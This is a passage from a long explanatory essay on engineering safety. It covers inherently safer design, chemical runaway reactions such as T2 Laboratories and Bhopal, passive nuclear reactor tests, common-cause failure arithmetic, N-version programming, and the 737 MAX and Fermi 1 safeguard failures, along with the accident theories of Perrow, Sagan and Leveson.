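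The operating record is encouraging but short. Based on their start-up and closing dates, the RBMKs have accumulated roughly 480 reactor-years since April 1986 without another runaway, though some of that time came before all the changes were in place. By the rule used for the X-29, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one accident in about 160 reactor-years.

### The RBMKs still running

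Russia is the only country that still runs RBMKs. In *Russia Extends Leningrad-4 Nuclear Plant Operating Licence For Five Years*, Kraev (2026) reported seven in January 2026: two at Leningrad, two at Kursk and three at Smolensk. All seven were still in service in October 2026. In *Russia*, the World Nuclear Association lists licences to 2027 for Smolensk 1 and to 2030 for Kursk 4 and both Leningrad units, and expects the last RBMKs to close by the mid-2030s.

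The graphite in these reactors also changes shape as it ages, which can distort the channels that run through it. During an overhaul of Smolensk 2 that began in February 2026, workers corrected the shape of the graphite around 156 fuel channels and replaced 25 control and protection system channels, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *На Смоленской АЭС успешно завершен ремонт энергоблока №2 с элементами модернизации*. Kursk 3 returned to full power on 18 May 2026 after work that included updating the same kind of channels, according to www1.ru's *RBMK-1000 gets a new lease on life* (2026).

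Russian planners considered replacing the Leningrad units with the MKER-1000, a version of the RBMK with different graphite spacing and more passive safety systems. They instead chose pressurised water reactors, in which the same water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons.

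## Designing the instability out, and what that leaves unsolved

When Russian planners chose pressurised water reactors for Leningrad, they eliminated the RBMK's positive void coefficient, so a loss of water no longer adds reactivity that the shutdown rods have to overcome. Chemical engineers have argued since the 1970s that designers should look for changes like this before adding safeguards. The best-known advocate of this approach was Trevor Kletz, who worked for the British chemical company ICI.

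### Kletz's case for removing the hazard

In 1974 a leak at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, caused an explosion that killed 28 people. The plant was oxidising cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. Kletz explained in *Inherently Safer Plants* that such plants hold large stocks of hot liquid under pressure because only a little of it reacts on each pass and the rest must be recycled. If the liquid escapes, it turns to vapour and spray. In a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", published the next year, he asked whether plants needed such large quantities.

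Dennis Hendershot's 2012 summary for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) groups the methods of inherently safer design under four headings: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

The manufacture of nitroglycerine is an example of minimising. An old process used stirred pots that held about a tonne, and the operators sat on one-legged stools so that they couldn't fall asleep while watching the temperature. Even so, pots sometimes overheated and exploded. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, most engineers would have responded by covering the pot with instruments and automatic valves. The nitroglycerine engineers instead asked why it had to be so big. They found that the chemicals reacted quickly once mixed but the mixing was slow, so they designed a small reactor that mixes them very fast. It holds about a kilogramme and produces about as much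 as the old pot. The flow of acid sucks in the glycerine, so if the acid stops, the glycerine stops too, without a controller.

One of Kletz's examples of substitution is replacing carbon with silica gel in the beds that purify helium at −196°C. The carbon can take up oxygen from impure helium and then explode. Silica gel is less efficient but can't burn. Moderating means using a dangerous material in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* traces this idea to 1867, when Alfred Nobel made dynamite by absorbing nitroglycerine in an inert carrier. A designer can simplify a storage tank for a non-flammable liquid by making it from translucent plastic, so that the operator can see the level and may not need a gauge.

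The article in Nuclear Engineering International puts such changes ahead of added protection, which can fail or be neglected. If the hazard is fire, the best choice is a material that doesn't burn. Fire insulation comes next because nobody has to switch it on, but it can fall off, or a worker can remove it for an inspection and forget to replace it. An automatic water spray may not work when needed, and a manual one also depends on an operator. Some companies work through these options in reverse, because new instructions cost less than new equipment, and new equipment costs less than rebuilding a plant. Added equipment makes a plant rely less on the operator but more on the people who design, install, test and maintain the equipment, and they make mistakes too.

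The article also discusses the 1984 leak of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. Working protective equipment would have made the consequences much less serious. But the plant did not need to store the chemical, because it was an intermediate, a substance that one step of the process produces and the next uses up. A few kilogrammes in a pipeline could have replaced the 100 tonnes in the tank.

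Kletz thought safeguards could sometimes be enough. In a 1978 passage that Hendershot quotes, he wrote that alternative processes might often be impossible to develop. Where a large stock was essential, he was sure that good design and operation could keep it under control. He asked only that designers of new plants make a small stock one of their aims.

### Why chemical reactions run away

Many industrial reactions release heat, and most speed up as they get hotter. This is positive feedback, and a cooling system has to overcome it. As a rule of thumb, a reaction's rate doubles with every 10°C. If x is the number of degrees by which the contents of a vessel are hotter than the coolant around it, then

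heat production = q₀ × 2^(x/10)

heat removal = h × x

Here q₀ is the heat the reaction produces at the coolant's temperature, and h is the heat the coolant removes for each degree that the reaction is hotter than the coolant. Production grows exponentially with temperature, while removal grows only linearly. The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov built a theory of ignition on this mismatch. Binous and Higgins (2012) explain in *The Semenov Model* that the temperature is steady when production equals removal.

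If q₀/h is 3°C, heat production equals heat removal at two temperatures, about 4°C and 36°C above the coolant. The contents settle at the lower one. If something warms them to 20°C above the coolant, removal exceeds production and they cool back down. If they get more than about 36°C above the coolant, production exceeds removal and the temperature runs away. The vessel is stable only within a limited range, like an unstable aircraft under control.

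If a fault halves the cooling, q₀/h becomes 6°C. A steady temperature is possible only if q₀/h is below about 5.3°C, so the contents will heat up until the ingredients run out or the vessel bursts, even though half the cooling still works.

Size also affects this balance, because a vessel produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. If a vessel is ten times as wide and ten times as tall, each litre of its contents has a tenth as much surface to cool it. Minimising the vessel's size therefore reduces both the chance of a runaway and its consequences.

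### The T2 Laboratories explosion

T2 Laboratories, a company with 12 employees in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a 2,500-gallon reactor. The operator heated the ingredients to about 150°C, after which the reaction produced enough heat to continue by itself. At about 180°C, the operator began letting water into a jacket around the reactor, and the water carried heat away as it boiled.

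On 19 December 2007, during T2 Laboratories' 175th batch, the operator reported a cooling problem. About ten minutes later the reactor exploded with the force of roughly 640 kilograms of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32. In *T2 Laboratories Explosion and Fire* (2009), the transcript of a public meeting, U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigators reported that the cooling system had no backup, so a single blocked pipe or failed valve could disable it. Workers could have attached hoses to another water supply by hand, but the runaway reaction did not leave them enough time.

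The investigators repeated the recipe with 50 grams of material. An unwanted, more energetic reaction began above roughly 200°C, about 17°C over the normal operating temperature. By 260°C the temperature was rising by nearly 40°C a second. French engineers teach this pattern as a standard scenario for assessing plants. In the Techniques de l'Ingénieur version, cooling fails, the intended reaction overheats, and the heat triggers another reaction such as decomposition.

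T2's owners did not know about the unwanted reaction. They had developed the process in a one-litre vessel and detected no release of heat, then went straight to full size. The full-size reactor held about 9,500 times as much, so if the two had the same shape, each litre had about a twenty-first as much cooling surface. The large reactor therefore built up heat that would have escaped unnoticed from the small one. Three of the first ten production batches overheated, but the owners did not investigate systematically. After batch 42 they increased the quantities by a third.

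The reactor had an emergency vent, but T2 had sized it for the hydrogen from normal production. It opened at about 28 times atmospheric pressure, and the reactor burst within ten seconds. The investigators thought a lower pressure setting would have opened the vent before the unwanted reaction started, which could have slowed or stopped the runaway.

The accident is weak evidence against add-on safeguards in general, because a backup water supply or a better vent might have prevented it. But T2 didn't know the reaction could happen, so it could not design a vent for it and had no reason to change the recipe. A smaller reactor would have limited the damage even from an unforeseen reaction, an advantage few safeguards offer.

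The same weakness also caused an accident in November 2024, when a runaway decomposition burst a reactor at a caramel-colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers. According to Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board finds runaway reaction caused Louisville reactor explosion*, the pressure rose faster than the emergency relief system could release it.

### Two reactors that shut themselves down

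On 3 April 1986, 23 days before the Chernobyl accident, engineers in Idaho tested Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) with its automatic shutdown disabled. EBR-II was a small power reactor with metal fuel and liquid sodium coolant. In one test, they switched off the main coolant pumps while the reactor was at full power, about 60 MW of heat. The core heated up quickly, reached its highest temperature after about 90 seconds, and then cooled as the chain reaction died down. In another test that day, also from full power, they stopped the removal of heat from the sodium.

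Planchon, Golden and colleagues reported in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* that natural processes shut the reactor down both times, without operator action or special devices in the core. The main process was thermal expansion. As the core heated up, it swelled and the sodium became less dense, so more neutrons escaped without splitting a nucleus. The temperature changes were mild, as the engineers had predicted, and nothing was damaged.

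The team had worked up to this gradually. *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* describes a series of tests in May 1985 at reduced power, which kept the core well below the temperature at which the fuel and its steel cladding start to melt together. The measurements agreed well with the predictions. But the results do not automatically apply to larger sodium-cooled reactors. Neutrons escape more easily from a small core, so expansion has a stronger effect, and in a large core boiling sodium can raise reactivity.

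China's HTR-PM, in Shandong province, is a full-scale power plant with two reactor modules. Helium carries heat away from the fuel, which is held in graphite-coated spheres. The helium enters the reactor at 250°C and leaves at 750°C, according to the German safety organisation GRS. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested each module by switching off the active power supply completely while the module was producing 200 MW of heat, about four-fifths of its design power.

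The chain reaction stopped within minutes in both tests, because a hotter core is less reactive. The technology site New Atlas reported that temperatures stabilised in about 35 hours and that the fuel did not deteriorate. Decay heat passed through the spheres and out through the reactor's walls without a pump. Zhe Dong, a member of the team, said in thinc.blog's *First Fool-Proof Nuke?* (2024) that every other commercial reactor had an emergency core cooling system but the HTR-PM did not need one.

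These tests are good evidence that a reactor's own physics can replace a shutdown system for certain faults, but they do not show that either reactor is safe against everything. The engineers chose the faults in advance and tested them on reactors in good condition, and neither test involved a broken pipe or a sudden addition of reactivity.

### Decay heat in reactors with stable cores

The reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Fukushima in Japan had negative void coefficients, and their chain reactions stopped as intended, but their fuel melted.

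Kletz put decay heat just after shutdown at about 6 per cent of full power, which is 180 MW in a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat. It falls to roughly 30 MW after an hour and 15 MW after a day, which is still enough to boil about 24 tonnes of water an hour. An HTR-PM module that had been running at 200 MW would have only about 1 MW to remove after a day.

At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down within seconds of the first fault. Coolant then escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and operators misread the situation, so they reduced the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Kletz also blamed the plant's layout. Hot water rises, so if the steam generators that remove the heat are well above the core, water can circulate without pumps. At Three Mile Island the generators were only a little higher than the core, and loops in the pipes filled with steam and blocked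 the flow. He wrote that with better layouts, natural circulation could remove heat equal to a quarter of full power, about four times the decay heat just after shutdown.

At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake triggered the shutdown systems of the three running reactors, and their chain reactions stopped. The tsunami that followed disabled most of the plant's power supplies. Cooling failed, and all three cores melted over the next few days. A more negative void coefficient would not have helped, because it affects only the chain reaction, which had already stopped.

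A stable core can still melt, because removing decay heat without pumps depends on other features of the design, such as its layout and power density. The HTR-PM produces about 3 MW per cubic metre of core, compared with about 100 MW in a typical pressurised water reactor. Low power density does not rule out a runaway, however, and the RBMK exploded even though it produced only about 4 MW per cubic metre.

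Some designers have tried to deal with both hazards at once. The Swedish PIUS reactor, which nobody has built, would sit in a pool of water containing boric acid, a neutron absorber. If its cooling system failed, natural circulation would draw this water through the core, stopping the chain reaction and carrying away decay heat. The pool would not need refilling for a week.

### Negative feedback that acts too late

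Even against changes in power, negative feedback is stabilising only if it acts soon enough. In a boiling-water reactor, a rise in power produces more steam, which lowers reactivity. But heat takes time to pass from the fuel into the water, and the steam takes time to move up through the core. A simple model is the earlier equation for a delayed controller, without its growth term:

dx/dt = −kx(t − τ)

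where x is the disturbance in power, k is the strength of the feedback and τ is the delay. Without a delay, every disturbance dies away, and a larger k makes it die away faster. With a delay, disturbances die away only if kτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Above that value each swing is bigger than the last, as with a controller that overcorrects. If k is 0.5 per second, the feedback can tolerate a delay of just over three seconds, but if k is 2 per second, the limit is less than 0.8 seconds. A more strongly negative coefficient can therefore make a reactor less stable.

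On 9 March 1988, both pumps that helped circulate water through the core of LaSalle 2, a boiling-water reactor in Illinois, stopped, and the reactor's power began to swing up and down. *Simulations of the recent Lasalle-2 incident with the BNL plant analyzer*, a study using a plant simulator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, attributed the swings to waves of steam and denser water moving through the core, reinforced by reactivity feedback. The reduced flow, colder incoming water and uneven distribution of power had made the reactor vulnerable to these swings.

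Engineers tested for this kind of instability using the decay ratio, which is the size of one swing divided by the size of the swing before it. Oscillations grow if the ratio is above one. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 88-39* (1988), the regulator accepted a calculated ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a core was stable. At 0.8, ten swings would reduce an oscillation to about a tenth of its original size. But *Update of BWR (boiling water reactor) owner's group stability initiatives* reports that calculations for LaSalle's core had led its operators to think oscillations unlikely, so they weren't fully prepared to respond. The instability came from the core's own stabilising feedback, and an add-on safeguard ended it. The automatic shutdown system tripped the reactor when the power went too high, and nothing was damaged.

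Designers thought they had solved the problem years earlier. *Instability in BWR NPPs* attributes the apparent solution to uranium oxide fuel, which releases its heat slowly and so weakens the effect of a quick power change on the steam. Manufacturers later changed the fuel and raised the power density, and oscillations reappeared from the late 1970s. NRC's *Inspection Report 50-397/92-30* describes an inspection prompted by a similar event at a plant in Washington state on 15 August 1992. American rules address the direction of a reactor's prompt feedback in General Design Criterion 11, and a separate criterion requires a plant to prevent power oscillations or to detect and suppress them.

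AECL pointed out in defending the CANDU that negative coolant feedback also raises reactivity when the coolant gets colder. Suppose a reactor loses 50 pcm of reactivity for every degree Celsius that its water warms. If a fault suddenly cools the water by 13°C, reactivity rises by 650 pcm, about the whole delayed-neutron fraction of uranium-235. The fuel's Doppler effect would offset some of this increase as power rose, but a coefficient twice as negative would double the initial increase. After LaSalle, NRC staff warned that restarting the pumps following a loss of feedwater heating could add reactivity while the power was already oscillating. Designers therefore have to keep the coefficient from being positive and also limit how negative it becomes.

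### Hazards that move and performance that is lost

Hendershot uses the phrase "inherently safer" only in relation to a specific hazard, or perhaps several, as the IAEA does with "inherent safety". He adds that a change that reduces one hazard affects others and may create new ones. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) restricts the phrase in the same way. Early refrigerators, for example, used toxic or flammable gases such as ammonia. Manufacturers replaced these with chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither toxic nor flammable in ordinary use but turned out to destroy the ozone layer. EBR-II's sodium had a similar drawback, because it burns in air and reacts violently with water.

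Engineers can estimate the size of each hazard, but their calculations don't determine which one people should prefer. Chemical Processing's *A New Spin on Safety* gives the example of choosing between a material that may cause cancer after long exposure and one that may cause a fire or explosion. People who agree on the facts may still choose differently, because the choice depends on their values.

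Some hazards come from the property that makes a product useful. Petrol has to burn, so no manufacturing process can remove the danger of fire, although a refinery can hold less of it. In other cases a safer design is possible but performs less well, as with silica gel in the helium purifier or a stable fighter that is heavier and less agile. The HTR-PM's low power density also has a drawback, because its core needs about 30 times the volume of a pressurised water reactor's to produce the same heat.

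Companies can also be slow to adopt a safer design even when it is cheaper. Kletz described a compact rotating machine called Higee that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment and hold far less hazardous liquid. Few companies used it. Managers doubted that rotating equipment would be reliable, and the saving was a small part of a whole project's cost, so project engineers saw little reason to risk unforeseen delays. This caution is partly justified because a new design lacks the operating experience that exposes hidden faults. But because caution also limits adoption, a shortage of inherently safer plants is not good evidence that they are impractical.

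*IST Trade-Offs* (2010), a conference talk on inherently safer technologies, argues that the more hazardous option is sometimes defensible, because proper safeguards can make its risk as low as that of the inherently safer alternative, or lower, though this takes more money and oversight. Kletz's remarks on large stocks are compatible with this. But the comparison holds only while the owner keeps funding and maintaining the safeguards. The writer in Nuclear Engineering International trusted Western companies to do that for their reactors, but admitted that, before Bhopal, such an accident would have seemed impossible at Union Carbide, the company involved.

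## Why several safeguards can fail together or cause accidents

Union Carbide's Bhopal plant had five safeguards against a leak of methyl isocyanate, and none of them stopped the 1984 leak. Engineers install several safeguards because one is likely to work when another fails. That reasoning is often right, and much of the safety of modern reactors and airliners depends on it. But safeguards can share a weakness that nobody notices until they all fail at once, and occasionally a safeguard causes an accident.

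### Defence in depth and its arithmetic

Defence in depth means arranging protection in successive layers, so that each can make up for failures in the one before. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes five layers for a nuclear plant: preventing faults, correcting those that occur, controlling the accidents designers planned for, limiting the damage from worse ones, and protecting people nearby if radioactive material escapes.

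Suppose three safety layers each fail once in 100 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the layer has to act. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason, such as a flood, a bad batch of parts or a technician who makes the same mistake on each. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures have a cause that disables every other layer too. If Q is the chance that a single layer fails, the chance that all three fail is

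((1 − β)Q)³ + βQ

With Q at 0.01 and β at 0.05, the first term is just under one in a million and the second is 0.0005. The total is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the figure for independent failures. A fourth layer with the same β would reduce the total by less than 0.2 per cent. To reach even two in a million, the designers would have to ensure that no more than about one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause.

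The beta-factor model makes the pessimistic assumption that a shared cause always disables every component. Analysts at the NRC prefer a version that separately counts failures disabling one, two or three components. If 95 per cent of failure events disabled one layer, 4 per cent disabled two and 1 per cent disabled all three, the chance of losing all three under their formula would be about 1 in 9,400, which is still about a hundred times higher than one in a million.

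The fractions are hard to measure because shared failures are rare, and for a new kind of machine β is largely a guess. The NRC's database contains 341 shared failures from 1989 to 2021, spread over many kinds of equipment. NRC analysts have pooled data from dissimilar components to get usable estimates, and they acknowledge that pooling can make an estimate too high or too low.

The Fukushima tsunami caused a common-cause failure on a much larger scale. Afterwards, only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators could still supply power. Designers had relied on the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety function to survive the failure of any one component. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, the engineered systems coped remarkably well with conditions beyond their design, but this criterion was inadequate against a flood. In its 2024 guidance on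 small modular reactors, the IAEA stressed that defence in depth must take full account of whether its levels are adequately independent.

### Voting among redundant channels

When any one of several layers can stop an accident, it doesn't matter if the others don't act. A flight controller is different because it acts all the time and its channels may issue conflicting commands. Engineers usually design it to follow the majority. Stein explained that surviving f failures takes 2f + 1 channels, so that working channels still outnumber faulty ones. One failure therefore requires three channels, and two require five. If each of three channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during an hour's flight, the chance of losing the majority is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million, provided the failures are independent.

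Each channel has its own sensors and clock, so even healthy channels produce slightly different numbers, and engineers have to decide how large a difference counts as a fault. If the threshold is too low, the system rejects healthy channels, and if it is too high, faulty ones stay in control. The problem is worse when a controller adds up its measurements over time, because small differences between channels then accumulate without limit.

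Engineers can solve this by giving every channel identical data and synchronising the clocks. Healthy channels then agree bit for bit, and any disagreement reveals a fault. But a mistake in the program is present in every copy, so every channel produces the same wrong output, and voting doesn't detect it. Stein called such errors generic faults.

For this reason the Space Shuttle had a fifth computer, different from its four main ones. Two of the Airbus A320's four main channels used one brand of microprocessor and two used another, and different teams wrote the software in different programming languages. But dissimilar channels disagree more in normal operation, which brings back the problem of choosing a threshold.

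### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Building software this way, known as N-version programming, is worthwhile only if separate teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and could not discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it.

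The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases and checked the results against a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

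About half the faults affected two or more programs, and some of these were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but sometimes wrong on a computer that rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

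Voting would still have helped. By calculation from the published counts, at least two programs in a randomly picked trio would have been wrong on about 37 cases in a million, compared with about 700 for an average program working alone. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19, but if the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600. Any of the six programs that never failed would have done as well alone as any trio, but nobody could have picked them out beforehand because all 27 had passed their acceptance tests.

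Knight and Leveson tested only one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and they did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. Cost later discouraged most developers from trying it. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap enough that people are experimenting with it again. But versions written by one model may share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students, and similar doubts apply to combining several AI safety methods.

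### Fermi 1: a safety part that blocked the coolant

A safeguard can cause an accident as well as fail to prevent one. At Enrico Fermi Unit 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, a safeguard caused part of the core to melt.

Sodium coolant entered the bottom of the reactor, where a steel cone directed it up into the fuel. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) describes how engineers screwed thin zirconium plates to the cone late in construction as a safety upgrade. If the coolant stopped flowing and the core melted, the plates would withstand more heat than the steel and help spread the molten fuel so it could cool. The Los Angeles Times' *50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit’* (2016) adds that spreading the fuel made it less likely to form a critical mass. In the IAEA's classification, the plates would have been category A passive safeguards, which have no moving parts.

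Two of them came loose, probably because the flowing sodium tore them away from their screws. In June 1966, sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than expected. By August the difference was over 40 per cent. The staff moved assemblies around in the core to see whether the temperatures would even out. On 5 October, as they raised the power, two assemblies overheated, and about 40 per cent of one and 25 per cent of the other melted.

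A plate had blocked about 97 per cent of the coolant to those assemblies, according to later calculations and experiments. The plant's engineers were slightly more cautious, writing in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (Costello, 1968) that tests had "reasonably confirmed" that the plate could have caused the melting. The plate was about a millimetre thick, and three screws had held it in place. To remove the other plates, engineers were developing a chisel that could cut off the screw heads from 12 metres above.

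The plates turned out to have had no offsetting benefit, because engineers later concluded that the complete loss of coolant flow they were meant for could not happen. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* argues that reviewers could have prevented the meltdown by asking what would happen if a plate broke loose. The reviewers had apparently considered only what the plates would do in an accident and overlooked what they might do during normal operation.

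### The Boeing 737 MAX: a correction based on one sensor

Unlike the X-29, the 737 MAX was a stable aircraft. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, and when the nose was very high, their casings produced extra lift. Pilots then needed less force on the control column to raise the nose further, whereas certification rules require the force to keep increasing as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In later flight tests, the US Federal Aviation Administration found the aircraft stable with or without MCAS.

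MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots corrected it more than 20 times before they lost control. All 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut power to the tail's trim motor, as Boeing had advised, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people.

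An early version of MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees, and only when the angle reading and a second kind of measurement both indicated a need. Boeing later let the safeguard move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time based on the angle reading alone. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within a few seconds.

The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also acts only once for each high-angle event, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column. With two sensors, the system can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong. Switching MCAS off is acceptable in that case because the aircraft can fly without it, whereas the X-29 could not fly without its controller.

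### Bhopal: safeguards out of service together

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal and started a reaction that gave off heat. A refrigeration system should have kept the tank cold enough to slow the reaction, but managers had shut it down months earlier. A scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby. Workers had removed a corroded section of the pipe leading to the flare tower, so the flare could not burn the gas. Water jets could not reach the top of the stack, where the gas was escaping, and the operators did not use the spare tank.

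The same pressures affected all the equipment at once, although each of these faults had its own explanation and they might have looked independent on paper. The plant was losing money, and its managers had cut staff and maintenance. It had also stopped making methyl isocyanate some weeks before, which may have made the safeguards seem less urgent, although the tanks were still full. An analyst who had multiplied the failure rates of well-maintained equipment would have badly underestimated the danger.

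Later studies also judged that the scrubber and the flare were too small for a release of this size, even if they had been working. The refrigeration was probably the most valuable protection the plant had lost, because it acted before the reaction could speed up.

### Perrow and Sagan on adding more safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that such cases are more than bad luck. His argument depends on two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to another, with little slack or time to intervene.

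Small faults are common in any large plant. In a complex plant, some will combine in ways nobody has foreseen, and in a tightly coupled one, the operators will not have time to work out what is happening. Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will occasionally have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

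Adding safeguards can make unexpected interactions more likely, because safeguards are parts too. A system with 20 parts has 190 pairs that might interact, and adding five safeguards raises that to 300. At Three Mile Island, the operators thought a valve that had stuck open was shut, partly because the lamp meant to help them monitor it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

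Perrow also thought that such systems make contradictory demands on the people running them. Local staff need freedom to investigate and improvise because the system is complex, but they also need to follow strict central rules and obey immediately because it is tightly coupled. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but keeping and improving many other technologies, including airliners and chemical plants.

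Tight coupling resembles a short doubling time, so Perrow's argument applies most strongly to unstable machines that change quickly. It applies less well to simple safeguards, such as a control rod that falls when its magnet loses power, because they add few interactions. A program that reads several sensors and overrides the pilot adds many. Perrow also gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes it easy to classify a system as dangerous after it has had an accident.

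The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases is a false alarm produced by an additional warning system during the Cuban missile crisis. The US military had hurriedly turned several radars towards Cuba to get earlier warning of an attack. On 28 October 1962, operators at one of them, in New Jersey, reported a missile heading for Florida. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated an attack just as a satellite appeared over the horizon.

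In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, Sagan described three ways in which redundancy can backfire. Extra safeguards may fail together or cause a failure, as when an additional guard turns out to be a thief. People may become less careful because they expect someone else to catch a problem. They may also use the extra protection to justify greater risks. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals at each rocket joint, and the second made damage to the first seem more tolerable. In January 1986 cold weather stiffened both, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch.

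A hypothetical example shows why there can be a best number of safety layers. Suppose a plant faces one dangerous situation a year, each layer fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and each layer has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing an accident by itself.

| Layers | All layers fail, per year | A layer causes an accident, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 100,000 | About 1 in 8,300 |
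| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 4 in 100,000 | About 1 in 25,000 |

The fourth layer makes the plant more dangerous even though it fails independently of the others. But three layers are still far better than one, so the question is when to stop adding safeguards.

### High-reliability organisations and the airline record

In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts observed work on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear plant. These organisations seemed to have fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. On a carrier, the group found that officers gave orders in the usual way during routine work, but when the deck was busy, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.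 This suggests that an organisation can combine central rules with local judgement, contrary to Perrow's view.

The researchers also found constant training, overlapping checks and rewards for reporting mistakes. In a well-known case, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine might suck it in. The ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation.

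Commercial flying became much safer over the same decades in which airliners acquired far more automation and many more layers of protection. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen from 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. Better engines, training and weather forecasts also contributed, but the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that added complexity generally makes a system more dangerous.

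Perrow could reply that he predicted accidents would happen, not that they would be frequent. Airlines also have an advantage that few other dangerous industries share. They operate tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators can usually recover the flight recorders and publish what went wrong. An accident kills hundreds of people at most, so the industry can tolerate learning from accidents in a way that the operators of a large reactor cannot. The airline record is therefore good evidence that layered safeguards can work after decades of correction, but weaker evidence about a new design with only a few machines in service.

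### Leveson on safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, who had run the programming experiment with Knight, later criticised both schools. In a 2009 article, she and three colleagues pointed out that some of the Berkeley group's organisations were not tightly coupled. A carrier can suspend landings, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that one delay does not immediately endanger others. She also objected that both schools tended to confuse reliability with safety. A part can be reliable but unsafe if it does exactly what its designers specified and the specification is wrong.

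One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Engineers had expected its legs to produce a brief false signal as they unfolded, and this probably happened. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. Each part worked as designed, so backup copies would not have helped.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats safety as a control problem for a whole system, including its managers and regulators. Each controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to act, information about the process it controls and an accurate model of how that process behaves. She looks for the causes of accidents in whichever of these was missing or wrong. MCAS received inaccurate data on the aircraft's angle of attack and had more authority than that data justified, while the pilots had no accurate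 model of MCAS. At Chernobyl, the operators' model of the reactor did not include the positive scram effect. At Bhopal, the managers who controlled the maintenance budget seem to have had a poor model of what they were giving up.

Her approach explains these accidents better than counting failed layers does, and it can reveal a dangerous interaction before anything breaks. However, it does not produce a probability, so it is less helpful in deciding how much protection is enough. An engineer choosing between two and three shutdown systems still needs something like the beta-factor calculation, however uncertain β is.

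### What makes layers trustworthy

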